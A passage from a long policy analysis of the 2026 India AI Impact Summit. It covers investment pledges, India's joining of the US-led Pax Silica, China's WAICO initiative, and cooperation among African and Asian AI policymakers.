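India's dependence on imports explains much of its attitude to large foreign companies. According to the government's Digital India website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". India has chosen to use foreign chips and models now and build its own services on top, rather than wait until it can make advanced ones itself. It treats the foreign companies as what Mishra calls "essential infrastructure".

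UPI is an example of how this can work. Indian banks and regulators control the payment system, although apps from Google and Walmart dominate its use. The arrangement gave hundreds of millions of people cheap payments and let India keep the power to set the rules, but India has been slow to use that power. The body that runs UPI announced a 30% cap on any one app's share of payments in 2020, then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

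With AI, the foreign company often controls the system itself as well as the app. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Price increases are a more ordinary risk. Lalwani said the usage allowances in AI subscriptions had already fallen to a fifth of their peak, as providers tried to make the plans profitable.

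India is protecting itself against both risks by developing alternatives at home, and it has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models to receive support. Some of the models launched at the summit beat leading foreign ones on regional tests, especially at understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. That makes them useful substitutes for foreign models in some public services, though they can't replace the most capable American systems.

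The summit was also an opportunity to attract investment. Vaishnaw said that pledges for infrastructure had passed $250 billion, with about $20 billion more for venture capital and advanced technology, according to *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). The largest pledges came from Indian companies, as Nolan's figures show:

| Company | Pledge | Period |
|---|---|---|
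| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure in India | Seven years |
| Adani | $100 billion for data centres running on renewable energy | By 2035 |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South, building on $17.5 billion already committed to India | By 2030 |

Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion, most of the headline total. For comparison, American technology giants were then expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone.

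Vaishnaw also said he expected up to $200 billion of investment within two years, which is hard to reconcile with these timetables. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, together they would invest a little over $50 billion in those two years. The rest would have to come from faster spending or other investors.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public total for money spent on the summit pledges. India's older semiconductor programme gives some idea of how long such projects take. By August 2026, India had approved 12 semiconductor projects with committed investment of ₹1.64 trillion, and three had begun commercial production. The summit pledges are good evidence that investors want to be in India, but it is too early to treat them as computing capacity that Indian users can rely on.

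### The charge that India dropped data sovereignty

For years, India was one of the most insistent defenders of national control over data. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data in India. The next year India refused to join a G20 declaration promoting the free flow of data across borders. More recently, a government working paper proposed that AI companies pay royalties for training models on copyrighted Indian material, which is close to what Brazil's AI bill would require.

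Mishra argues in the online magazine 9DASHLINE that India abandoned this position at the summit. In his view, the government could have championed a fairer system for developing countries, but it sought investment from companies it had criticised and was content with "a seat at the global power table". He also thinks India undermined its talk of data sovereignty by joining Pax Silica the day after Modi's speech.

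The criticism fairly describes the summit. Modi said that data belongs to those who generate it, which is close to Lula's complaint. But he did not say how people or countries would enforce that ownership, or whether companies should pay.

However, the charge dates the change too late. Earlier drafts of India's 2023 data protection law required much more local storage, but the final law already allowed companies to send personal data abroad, except to countries the government restricts. India has kept some of its older policy, including the central bank's order, but its priority has moved from where data is stored to whether Indians can build something with it. In the terms Beatriz Vasconcellos used for Brazil, India now puts technological sovereignty ahead of data sovereignty.

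India usually answers complaints about its partners by saying that it deals with all sides. It helped found the Non-Aligned Movement during the Cold War, and today its diplomats speak of strategic autonomy, which means cooperating with rival powers without joining any of their camps. India chaired BRICS the same year it joined Pax Silica. Mishra accepts that this policy makes some of the contradictions understandable.

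The answer is convincing against the claim that India has simply sided with Washington. It is less convincing on data, because a policy of dealing with everyone does not determine the terms of each deal. India could welcome Google and Microsoft and still demand payment for training data, or a guarantee that they will not cut off services.

India is also less even-handed in technology than in diplomacy. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash, and the large foreign AI partnerships announced at the summit were mostly with American companies. With fewer rival suppliers to choose from, India has less bargaining power when it negotiates over data.

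## The American and Chinese offers, and India's entry into Pax Silica

The United States and China both courted developing countries with AI technology in 2026. American officials were selling chips, cloud services and models, with loans to help pay for them. China promoted a new international organisation in Shanghai and models that anyone can download. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, on 20 February, during the summit. Brazil did not join, and in July it signed the founding agreement of the Chinese-led organisation.

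### The American objection to global governance

The head of the American delegation, Kratsios (2026), said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that governments needed rules to earn the public's trust, and that the Trump administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. But he thought AI governance "must be local", because different peoples have different needs. He accused international forums of spreading fear, and singled out the UN's new forum on AI governance, the Global Dialogue.

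Kratsios also argued that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and hurts the developing countries it is supposed to help by keeping them out of the AI economy. India's government worries about small developers for similar reasons, and the argument has some force. But it does not address Lula's main complaint, which was about income and ownership. Kratsios came closest to that subject when he listed "equity", along with climate, among the obsessions that he said serve as excuses for bureaucracy.

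Taken literally, the principle of local governance would protect Brazil's AI and digital markets bills from American interference, but Brazilian officials have good reason to doubt that Washington will leave local rules alone when they cost American companies money. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered Pix, the country's payment system, and its treatment of American digital companies.

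### American technology as a path to sovereignty

Kratsios told governments that no country could build every layer of AI technology by itself. He advised them to buy the best components now, while their own companies caught up. He said of the infrastructure that American companies would supply, "They build it; it's yours." Buying this way, he said, would give governments "strategic autonomy", the phrase Indian diplomats use for their foreign policy.

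The main channel is the American AI Exports Program, which sells packages of American technology abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the program's new parts. If Ghana's health ministry wanted a system that answers patients' questions in Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language, an American company could supply the chips and the data centre. Under the National Champions Initiative, the package could also include a Ghanaian company's model. The US Export-Import Bank or a new fund at the World Bank could help pay for the system, and volunteers from the Tech Prosperity Corps, a new part of the Peace Corps, could help the ministry get it running.

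This is more practical than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. It deals with the two obstacles that Kratsios said were particular to developing countries, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. But the ministry would have to repay any loan, and much of the money would go to American suppliers.

In Beatriz Vasconcellos's terms, the offer gives a country more control over data than over operations. Ghana could own the data centre and keep encrypted patient records inside the country. It would still depend on American companies for replacement chips, software updates and newer models, and the American government can interrupt that supply. In the summer of 2026 it held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion that July, at which participants said that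 many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to the leading American models. Washington describes these members as trusted partners, so a country outside the group would have at least as much reason to worry.

### Why Washington endorsed the declaration

The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, and it does not appear to have publicly explained why it treated New Delhi differently. The voluntary commitments that Brookings points to can't fully explain the change, because the Paris statement was also non-binding.

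The New Delhi text differed from the Paris statement more in subject matter than in legal status. The Paris statement listed avoiding market concentration and coordinating international governance among its priorities, and it acknowledged the UN's work on AI. The New Delhi text was largely about adoption, which Kratsios had also come to promote, and it did not mention the UN. The omissions that bothered Lula therefore probably made the text easier for Washington to endorse.

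India's role as host may also have mattered. It had joined Pax Silica the day before the declaration came out, and a public American refusal to endorse the text would have embarrassed a new partner for little gain. Kratsios had dismissed "purely symbolic" international efforts in his speech, but endorsing a symbolic text also commits a government to little.

### What Pax Silica's members agree to

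Groups like Pax Silica exist because of how AI chips are made. A company that designs them in California depends on refined minerals, Dutch machines that print the circuits, and factories in Taiwan or South Korea. Its customers need large amounts of electricity to run the chips. Some of these steps have only a few suppliers, and China dominates the refining of many of the minerals. A government that controls one step can hold up the steps that follow, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths.

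The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce this risk among countries it trusts. Tanner and colleagues note that the founding declaration is non-binding. Members agree to look for partnerships along the whole chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and logistics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in March that the State Department had always said the group was more about AI than chips, although much of the Indian press presented it as a semiconductor club.

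Pax Silica aims to build a coalition to compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, has said that it "is not about China, but about America". Few outsiders accept that description, and the Atlantic Council's fits the membership better.

Members have gained fairly little so far. The benefit most relevant to AI is what the State Department calls a "concierge service", in which American diplomats help partner countries buy advanced chips. Helberg also told the news agency IANS about specific projects, including $50 million for a cargo-tracking system in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines (Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026). The Panama system would compare customs declarations with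 shipping records so that trusted shipments of chips and minerals could pass more quickly.

Money is the weakest part of the offer. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, but journalists could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The full $250 million would be about a sixteenth of what Brazil intends to spend on its own AI plan. At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap.

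The group has still grown quickly. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, it admitted Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought it to 24 members, apparently the latest published count. Earlier members include the United States, India, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

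The ten earlier members just listed went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration gives shared definitions of what needs protecting, from software and components to power grids and ports.

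### India's accession and the statement of 20 February

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, signed India's accession to Pax Silica with Helberg on the sidelines of the summit. According to CircleID, India was the twelfth member. The same day, India and the United States signed the AI Opportunity Partnership at an event that Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman attended.

According to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), the governments promised in their joint statement to work for a global approach to AI that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The day before, Lula had asked for a global approach led by the UN.

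The United States reused the partnership's name in June for a joint statement with 34 other countries. Those governments committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Although Washington rejects global governance, it is gathering international support for its own view of how countries should regulate AI, working outside the UN with governments it chooses.

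India is moving towards an AI law despite its statement with the United States. The law may be light enough to suit both governments, but a promise to be friendly to innovation still allows India a wide range of rules.

### China's offer

China sent only a small delegation to New Delhi but endorsed the declaration. Its most useful offer to developing countries was downloadable AI models, which are available with or without a summit. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models on their own machines and adapt them.

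A country that runs an openly released Chinese model on its own servers has more control over operations than one that pays for access to a closed American model. If Ghana's health ministry did this, for example, the developer could not raise the price or switch the model off. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July discussion thought these releases had done more than Chinese diplomacy to build up other countries' abilities. Participants also said that some companies were turning to Chinese models because American ones were too expensive or hard to get.

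Chinese models have drawbacks. They often avoid or slant political subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, which is presumably why Kratsios advertised American models as free of "embedded political orthodoxies". Downloading one model also does not guarantee access to the next, and commercial pressure has already made Chinese companies less consistent about openness. American companies publish some models as well, so the difference in openness is one of degree.

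A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and China has much less to offer there. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. For many countries the practical choice may be to run a Chinese model on American chips, an option neither government discusses much when promoting its own technology.

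China set out its diplomatic offer at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). President Xi Jinping said there that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country, the German broadcaster DW reported. He promised to help developing countries build AI capacity and warned of "new historical injustices" if they were left out.

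The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, and Lula had mentioned the proposal in New Delhi. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. At least seven more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

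Participants in the July discussion described WAICO as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They may be right about the commitments, since the organisation is too new to have a record. But they were wrong to say it had few African members. Ten of the 29 founding members are African, according to the Reuters report in ThePrint's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). None of the Pax Silica members named above is African.

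### Has India joined the American side?

Görgen argues in CircleID that by joining Pax Silica, the largest democracy in the Global South formalised its alignment with a technology bloc led by Washington. What India actually signed supports a weaker claim. In February and November it agreed to:

- look for partnerships with other members along the AI supply chain;
- diversify its suppliers and reduce excessive dependence on any of them;
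- help protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and unauthorised access;
- cooperate through five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

These are political promises. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the November text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measure needs a later decision by the governments. The text does not name China, although its language on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer is plainly about China. India remains free to buy Chinese equipment, use Chinese models and stay in BRICS. The United Arab Emirates also belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

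India also kept up its relations with China, which had been improving since the two countries agreed on border patrols in October 2024. In August 2025 Modi visited China for the first time in seven years. In 2026 India chaired BRICS, of which China is the largest member, and obtained China's endorsement of its AI declaration. During the summit, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India was rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China more confidently than any other country.

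That description fits India's diplomacy better than its choice of technology partners. India has signed two Pax Silica declarations and an AI statement with the United States. It is not among the reported signatories of WAICO, though its BRICS partners Russia, Brazil and Indonesia signed. WAICO's founders also include Pakistan, which would make membership awkward for India regardless of its view of China.

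The San Francisco meeting is stronger evidence of India's alignment with the United States than its accession to Pax Silica in February. The State Department called the meeting a retreat for founders, and most of the other governments there were American allies or close security partners. Chinese state media saw the result as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten countries of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

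On balance, India has leaned towards the United States in AI without giving up its freedom to deal with China. The working groups could change that if they lead India to restrict exports to China, or to keep Chinese suppliers out of its data centres for reasons other than its own security disputes. Görgen's description would then be much more accurate. The groups were only weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to judge them.

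### What Brazil loses by staying out

Görgen is more worried about Brazil, which he argues in CircleID has a seat "at the table where principles are celebrated" but not at the one where governments write the real rules. He says that without the concierge service, Brazil is at a structural disadvantage in getting the chips it needs to train its own language models, and that the gap will widen with each generation of technology.

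He is right that Pax Silica members get help that Brazil does not, but that help is easy to overrate. Brazilian companies can buy American chips commercially without Brazil joining, though they have no American diplomat to press their case. The Biden administration had planned to cap chip sales to most of the world, including Brazil and India, but Trump dropped that rule in 2025, before it took effect.

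India's experience also suggests that membership does not give a country priority access to chips. Eight months after India joined, Indian companies such as Juspay still faced long waits for them. The waits might have been longer if India had stayed out, but if membership made a large difference, some effect should have been visible by then.

Brazil's more immediate problem is the cost of computing at home. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, said that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects at his university, he would spend half on cloud storage from foreign companies such as Amazon or Huawei, according to ISTOÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026). Diplomatic help with buying chips would help him little unless Brazil also paid for data centres to house them.

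Görgen's argument is stronger as a warning about the future. If chips become scarcer or Washington brings back general limits on exports, the United States will probably give its partners priority. Brazil would then have few alternatives, because China has much less computing power to spare than the United States.

Joining Pax Silica also has drawbacks, some of which Görgen concedes. He writes that Brazil's absence is "not necessarily a strategic disadvantage in the short term", because members take on obligations to align with American export and security policy. The current texts don't go as far as obliging members to align, but the pressure to do so would be real. China is Brazil's largest trading partner, and Huawei supplies much of the equipment in Brazil's telephone networks. Membership would also be hard to reconcile with Lula's insistence that Brazil wants no part in a new Cold War.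 Staying out was a reasonable choice in 2026, because joining would certainly have harmed Brazil diplomatically and might not have improved its access to chips.

It is less clear that Brazil was ever asked to choose. On 1 August, Correio do Brasil announced in a headline that Brazil had rejected the American group (*Brasil rejeita ‘Pax Silica’, e integra governança global de IA*, 2026), but the article describes Brazil's signature of the WAICO agreement and mentions no American invitation or Brazilian refusal. No invitation or refusal appears to have become public by early December. Brazil was not among the ten members that joined the American group in June, who included its neighbour Argentina, or among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco.

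Joining WAICO also has political drawbacks for Brazil. Lula said in New Delhi that the Chinese initiative could not replace the UN, and five months later his government became a founder of WAICO. Brazilian officials say that Brazil must not depend on either the Chinese or the Western model, and that they talk to every initiative that might help its digital sovereignty. That is consistent with Lula's speech if Brazil treats WAICO as a source of technology and training rather than of rules. But an agreement to found an international organisation is a more formal step than a non-binding declaration, so if India took sides by joining Pax Silica, Brazil may have done so by joining WAICO.

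Joining the Chinese-led WAICO does not in itself rule out joining the American-led Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. The United States has a reason to want Brazil as a member, because Brazil has large reserves of critical minerals, which it has also agreed to develop with India. An invitation still looks unlikely soon, because Lula won re-election in October after promising tighter regulation of digital platforms, most of which are American.

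## Cooperation among officials from Indonesia, Uganda, Ghana and other countries

In New Delhi on 16 February, three days before Lula made his case for the UN, officials from Africa and Asia discussed how developing countries could help each other with shortages of chips, data and trained staff. Some of this help is available now. Global rules on AI could take years to agree, and countries with these shortages would gain little from them in the meantime.

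The main reason for officials to seek advice from another developing country is that its methods are more likely to fit their own. Sharma and Munga (2026) argue in the Carnegie Endowment article *South-South AI Collaboration* that many developing countries face the same obstacles, such as scattered data and too few specialists. So a policy that worked in one is often easier to adapt in another. These countries also tend to want similar things from AI, mostly tools for farming, health, education and public services rather than the most advanced models.

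Computing power is much harder to share than data or advice. A set of crop photographs costs a lot to collect but almost nothing to copy, and advice on drafting rules is easy to pass on. But a Ugandan researcher and an Indian one can't use the same chip at the same time, so somebody has to pay for each extra hour of computing.

### What the officials asked for

Kautsarina Adam coordinates data protection and information security at Indonesia's communications ministry. She told the news agency ANI that Indonesia wanted AI to improve its economy, and hoped to benefit in skills, public awareness and regulation. "We can use data set from India", she added, as Adhana reported. Recordings of Hindi speakers are little use for a voice assistant in Javanese, but Indian chest X-rays or images of rice diseases might transfer fairly well.

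Irene Karungi Sekitoleko, a senior infrastructure engineer at Uganda's ICT ministry, wanted to learn how India writes its governance frameworks and expands local projects. She also asked for partnerships on computing power because, she said, "we don't have enough infrastructure". Uganda would need a separate agreement to benefit from India's chip subsidy.

Ghana was further along with its AI policy. Maxwell Ababio, head of technology and ethics at its Data Protection Commission, said the country was finalising a national AI strategy and working with Rwanda through policy networks. He said Ghana had already learned a lot from India, which he called "part of our network".

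The ANI report records what these officials hoped for. It describes the summit as a place to turn aspirations into "actionable partnerships", but mentions no signed agreement, data transfer or reserved computing time. The three were specialists rather than ministers, so they probably could not have committed their governments to spending money.

### The Policymaker Network and its playbook

Ababio was almost certainly referring to the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which grew out of a 2021 training programme for officials. According to *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024), about 20 officials founded the network in Cape Town in March 2022. They came from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana, and Indonesia joined in 2024. GIZ, Germany's development agency, supports the network through the FAIR Forward project, which the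 German development ministry funds.

The network's founding member from India was a state government. By 2026 the network had a closer link to the national government, because Rama Devi Lanka, who had represented Telangana at the network's 2024 meeting, appeared at the summit for NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. But the IT ministry, which runs the IndiaAI Mission, controlled the chips and datasets that other members wanted.

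Adam and Sekitoleko spoke at a public panel the network held on 16 February. Khatter (2026) reports in *The Talk*, a summit bulletin from the Indian research group CUTS International, that officials from Kenya, South Africa and the German ministry joined them. Speakers named three shared problems: too little compute, fragmented regulation and limits on moving data across borders.

Representatives of all seven member countries then met in a closed workshop to discuss infrastructure, data sharing, regulation and safety. The workshop led to a discussion paper on how countries can move from using AI to producing it, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *South-South Cooperation driving inclusive development at AI Impact Summit India*, an article on the German ministry's website. The paper does not appear to be public. GIZ's list of the project's work, *Key actions of FAIR Forward with links to key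 information* (2026), links to the ministry's article instead of the paper. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the paper sets any tasks, deadlines or budget.

The network also presented its AI Policy Playbook, a guide to writing AI policy published about a year earlier. It mainly recommends that governments start from local needs, write plans they can afford, consult widely and train their own officials. In one of its examples, Ghana and Rwanda listed their strengths and weaknesses in AI, then checked the results in workshops with companies, researchers and others. In another, people working in AI in Kenya decided that an approaching election made it a bad time to start a national policy, so they wrote a practical guide for developers.

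The playbook also advises governments to think critically before copying the first rules to come out of the European Union, China or the United States. It does not cover laws, and as of June 2024, none of the seven countries it reviews had begun to carry out its AI policy. GIZ's *Lessons Learned* reports that several countries took three to four years to draft, debate and adopt a strategy before they could start to implement it.

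### How the proposed tools would work

The panel proposed cooperation through regulatory sandboxes, shared playbooks, staff exchanges and joint audits of AI systems. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which the regulator lets a company use a new product with a limited number of people for a limited time, then decides what rules should apply. Sharma and Munga suggest that regulators from several developing countries could run such trials together.

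Take a Ghanaian company that has built a phone app to identify maize diseases from photographs, and wants to offer it in Uganda as well. A joint trial could go like this:

1. Regulators in the two countries agree on the test in advance. They choose 500 farmers in each country and one growing season, and hire agronomists to check the app's answers.
2. The company gets temporary permission on certain conditions. It must tell farmers that the app is experimental, protect their photographs and locations, and compensate them if bad advice costs them a crop.
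3. The regulators compare results. They might find that the app is right 90% of the time in Ghana but only 70% in Uganda, where the maize varieties and diseases are different.
4. Each regulator makes its own decision. Ghana approves the app, while Uganda tells the company to retrain it on Ugandan photographs and try again.

Uganda would not have to repeat the checks on how the company stores data, which would be the same in both countries. It would still have to test the app's accuracy on Ugandan farms. Tools trained mostly on data from plantations in Latin America or Southeast Asia can misdiagnose diseases on a Ugandan coffee farm, an example given in *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026).

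A joint sandbox needs regulators with the legal power to grant temporary exemptions and enough staff to supervise the trial. Countries short of specialists may struggle to provide the staff, although sharing the work would help.

In a joint audit, several regulators would share the cost of examining a system that all their countries use, such as a large foreign chatbot. Paul Plantinga of South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council told the network's 2024 meeting that "Traditional audits don't work for generative AI", according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*. He wanted auditors to examine a system's governance, its underlying model and the applications built on that model. Seven countries could examine the model together once, and each could then check its own applications. A company would also find it harder to refuse access to seven governments than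 to one, though none of them could easily force a foreign developer to provide access to its model.

Staff exchanges are simpler. A Ugandan engineer could spend six months with the people who run India's compute pool and take their methods home. But Uganda would lose a scarce specialist for that time, and perhaps permanently if a private company hired the engineer afterwards.

Cooperation among officials takes longer than donors tend to expect. GIZ planned the network for two years, but its staff found that the most meaningful exchanges happened after three to five years. Indian and Indonesian policymakers held an exchange only in the fifth year.

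### Three ways to pool resources

Sharma and Munga published their article three days before the panel. They propose three ways to cooperate, all of which go beyond exchanging advice.

One way to cooperate is to build on existing national programmes. The IndiaAI Mission could work with the Africa AI Council, a new continental body, to give African start-ups and researchers access to shared computing. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing already does something similar on a smaller scale for researchers across southern Africa. A small country can use such a centre without building its own.

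The second is to create what they call "practice spaces", in which people doing the technical work meet regularly and test things together. They suggest working groups with a narrow subject, each required to produce something usable by a deadline. In a group on compute, for example, IndiaAI, Brazil's public computing centres and southern African hosts could write joint guidance on buying and sharing capacity. This is one of the few proposals from the time of the summit that would give Brazil a practical role alongside India and African countries.

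Under the third pathway, governments would put their own money into shared projects, and development banks and pooled funds such as the Africa AI Fund would add more. Sharma and Munga warn that without domestic financing, cooperation could reinforce a country's dependence on others.

This cooperation draws partly on earlier projects that had mixed results. From the 1970s, Brazil's agricultural research agency, Embrapa, took farming methods from the Brazilian savannah to countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Yields improved in some regions, but the methods also contributed to soil damage and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia later developed versions that used less water. India's Pan-African e-Network, which linked Indian universities and hospitals with African ones, suffered from delays and confusion about who was responsible for what. Both cases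 suggest that receiving countries need their own experts to adapt what they are given.

Money matters most for compute, but the sums need not be large. If the suppliers of India's underused compute pool charged African users the roughly ₹115 per GPU-hour they had bid at home, 100,000 hours would cost ₹11.5 million (about $125,000), enough to train two speech models on 64 chips for a month each. A development bank or some African governments could easily pay for this. The network had not announced any such arrangement by early December 2026.

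### A support network rather than a coalition

The Policymaker Network says its mission is to be both a "support network" and a "collective voice" for African and Asian policymakers. There is much better evidence that it works as a support network than as a collective voice. It does not appear to have published a common position on any of the questions that divided governments in New Delhi, such as whether the UN should lead on rules or whether companies should pay for data. Nalwoga, in her assessment of the summit, urged African governments to use the African Union's AI strategy to develop common negotiating positions, which suggests they did not yet have any.

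The network's members also divided over the summit declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the text with a list of 92 endorsers, which includes India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda but not Ghana, South Africa or Uganda. Whatever the reasons, the split suggests that the network has no common position, because a coalition with one would normally act together on a text that required so little of its endorsers.

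Members have also made different choices about the larger powers. India is in Pax Silica, while Indonesia is a founder of WAICO. The network covers only Africa and Asia, so Brazil is not in it, and Lula could not have used it as a ready-made bloc even if its members had agreed with him.

Dependence on Germany also limits the network. GIZ's staff call outside support for national AI policy "inherently sensitive", because a policy loses legitimacy if people see it as the work of foreigners, so they tried to stay in the background. In one large African country, GIZ hired a contractor to run the consultation and draft the strategy with the ministry, and acted only as a neutral facilitator. No public evidence shows that Germany has steered the network's positions. Still, Germany joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and a group that relies on German money might hesitate to campaign against the interests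 of Germany or its allies.

The project's approach to data is also hard to reconcile with hard bargaining. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the African technology company Qhala, said in December 2025 that developing countries had "a bargaining chip" in their data, populations and rare minerals, according to Lokmat Times' *Global South stakeholders identify key frictions and solutions for AI scaling* (2025). Countries can bargain with data only if they can withhold it. FAIR Forward and its partners have released 91 open datasets, and by May 2026 users had downloaded the language data more than 250,000 times, as Dubey and colleagues report. Open release is very useful to a small company in Kampala that needs speech recordings, but it also lets large foreign companies use much of the same material without the payment that Lula wanted.

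Licences can narrow this gap. GIZ's staff suggest "share-alike" terms, which oblige anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms, though they concede that these are hard to enforce. LatAm-GPT, a language model project coordinated from Chile, has a stricter arrangement. More than thirty institutions contribute data but keep control of it, and they license it only for agreed uses such as training and testing the model. Countries that want to bargain over data would need something closer to this arrangement, which would make the data less convenient for everyone to use.

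### What these countries did after the summit

Ghana moved fastest of the three countries whose officials spoke to ANI. President John Mahama launched its national AI strategy in Accra on 24 April 2026 and said that Ghana would not remain a "passive consumer of emerging technologies", according to the Ministry of Communications' *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026). NewsGhana's *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs Clean Business Data First* reports that the strategy aims to collect one trillion tokens of local data by 2030. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models learn from.

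Mahama also promised $250 million for a national AI computing centre and $20 million to carry out the strategy in the short to medium term, according to *Gov't to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*, from Ghana's Information Services Department. The sum for the centre is about a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, though Ghana has roughly a fortieth of India's population. Spending that money would be much stronger evidence of Ghana's commitment than anything its officials said in New Delhi.

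In July, Ghana's government committed to a ten-year plan with annual milestones. B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026) presented this as an answer to "implementation doubts". In November the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, was still calling for more international cooperation and investment in digital infrastructure, according to The Herald Ghana's *Ghana urges global partnerships to bridge AI and digital infrastructure gap* (2026).

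Uganda was slower. Its cabinet had asked for an AI policy, but officials widened the work into a strategy for emerging technologies, the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance explained. The ministry consulted companies and others in March and expected to finish by June, according to Uganda Online's *Uganda's AI Strategy Set for June Launch Amid New China Partnership* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry met that date. The same report describes a new agreement with a Chinese partner that promises 300 scholarships, 50,000 jobs and technology transfer over five years. The jobs figure deserves scepticism, but the agreement shows that Uganda was looking beyond India for the help Sekitoleko had asked for.

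At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July, Uganda argued that developing countries must help shape the rules and standards for AI, a view close to Brazil's. *Uganda Calls for AI Governance to Be Shaped with Developing Countries* (2026), from Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, reports that a junior minister delivered the statement on behalf of the country's president. The minister was not speaking for the Policymaker Network.

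Indonesia had drafted two presidential regulations on AI by late 2025, one with a national roadmap and one on ethics. It is unclear whether either had taken effect by December 2026.

Like India, other members were writing their own rules. Kenya's AI bill would create an independent commissioner and set extra requirements for high-risk systems, but it was not yet law in June, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). South Africa published a draft policy for comment in April. The responsible department called it a "point of departure" rather than its final approach (UCT Libraries, *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026).

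Drafts are easier to align than finished laws, so this was a good time to address the fragmented regulation that the panel had complained about. If Kenya and South Africa defined a high-risk system the same way, for instance, a company could prepare one set of safety documents for both. The network gives officials a place to compare drafts but cannot require governments to change them.

The network may also lose its funding. The German ministry dates FAIR Forward's work from 2019 to 2026, and BMZ Digital.Global's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* describes most of that work in the past tense. In the project's impact report, a ministry official writes that Germany "remains committed to future action, policy-shaping and joint learning", but this statement does not commit any funding. No government or donor appears to have said publicly that it will pay for the network after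 2026.

The seven governments could probably fund it themselves, since its 2024 meeting in Kenya involved only 22 policymakers. Video calls would be cheaper, but GIZ's staff found that longer meetings in person were crucial for building trust, so the members would lose a lot if they stopped paying for travel.

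## The text of the New Delhi Declaration and Brazil's reservations

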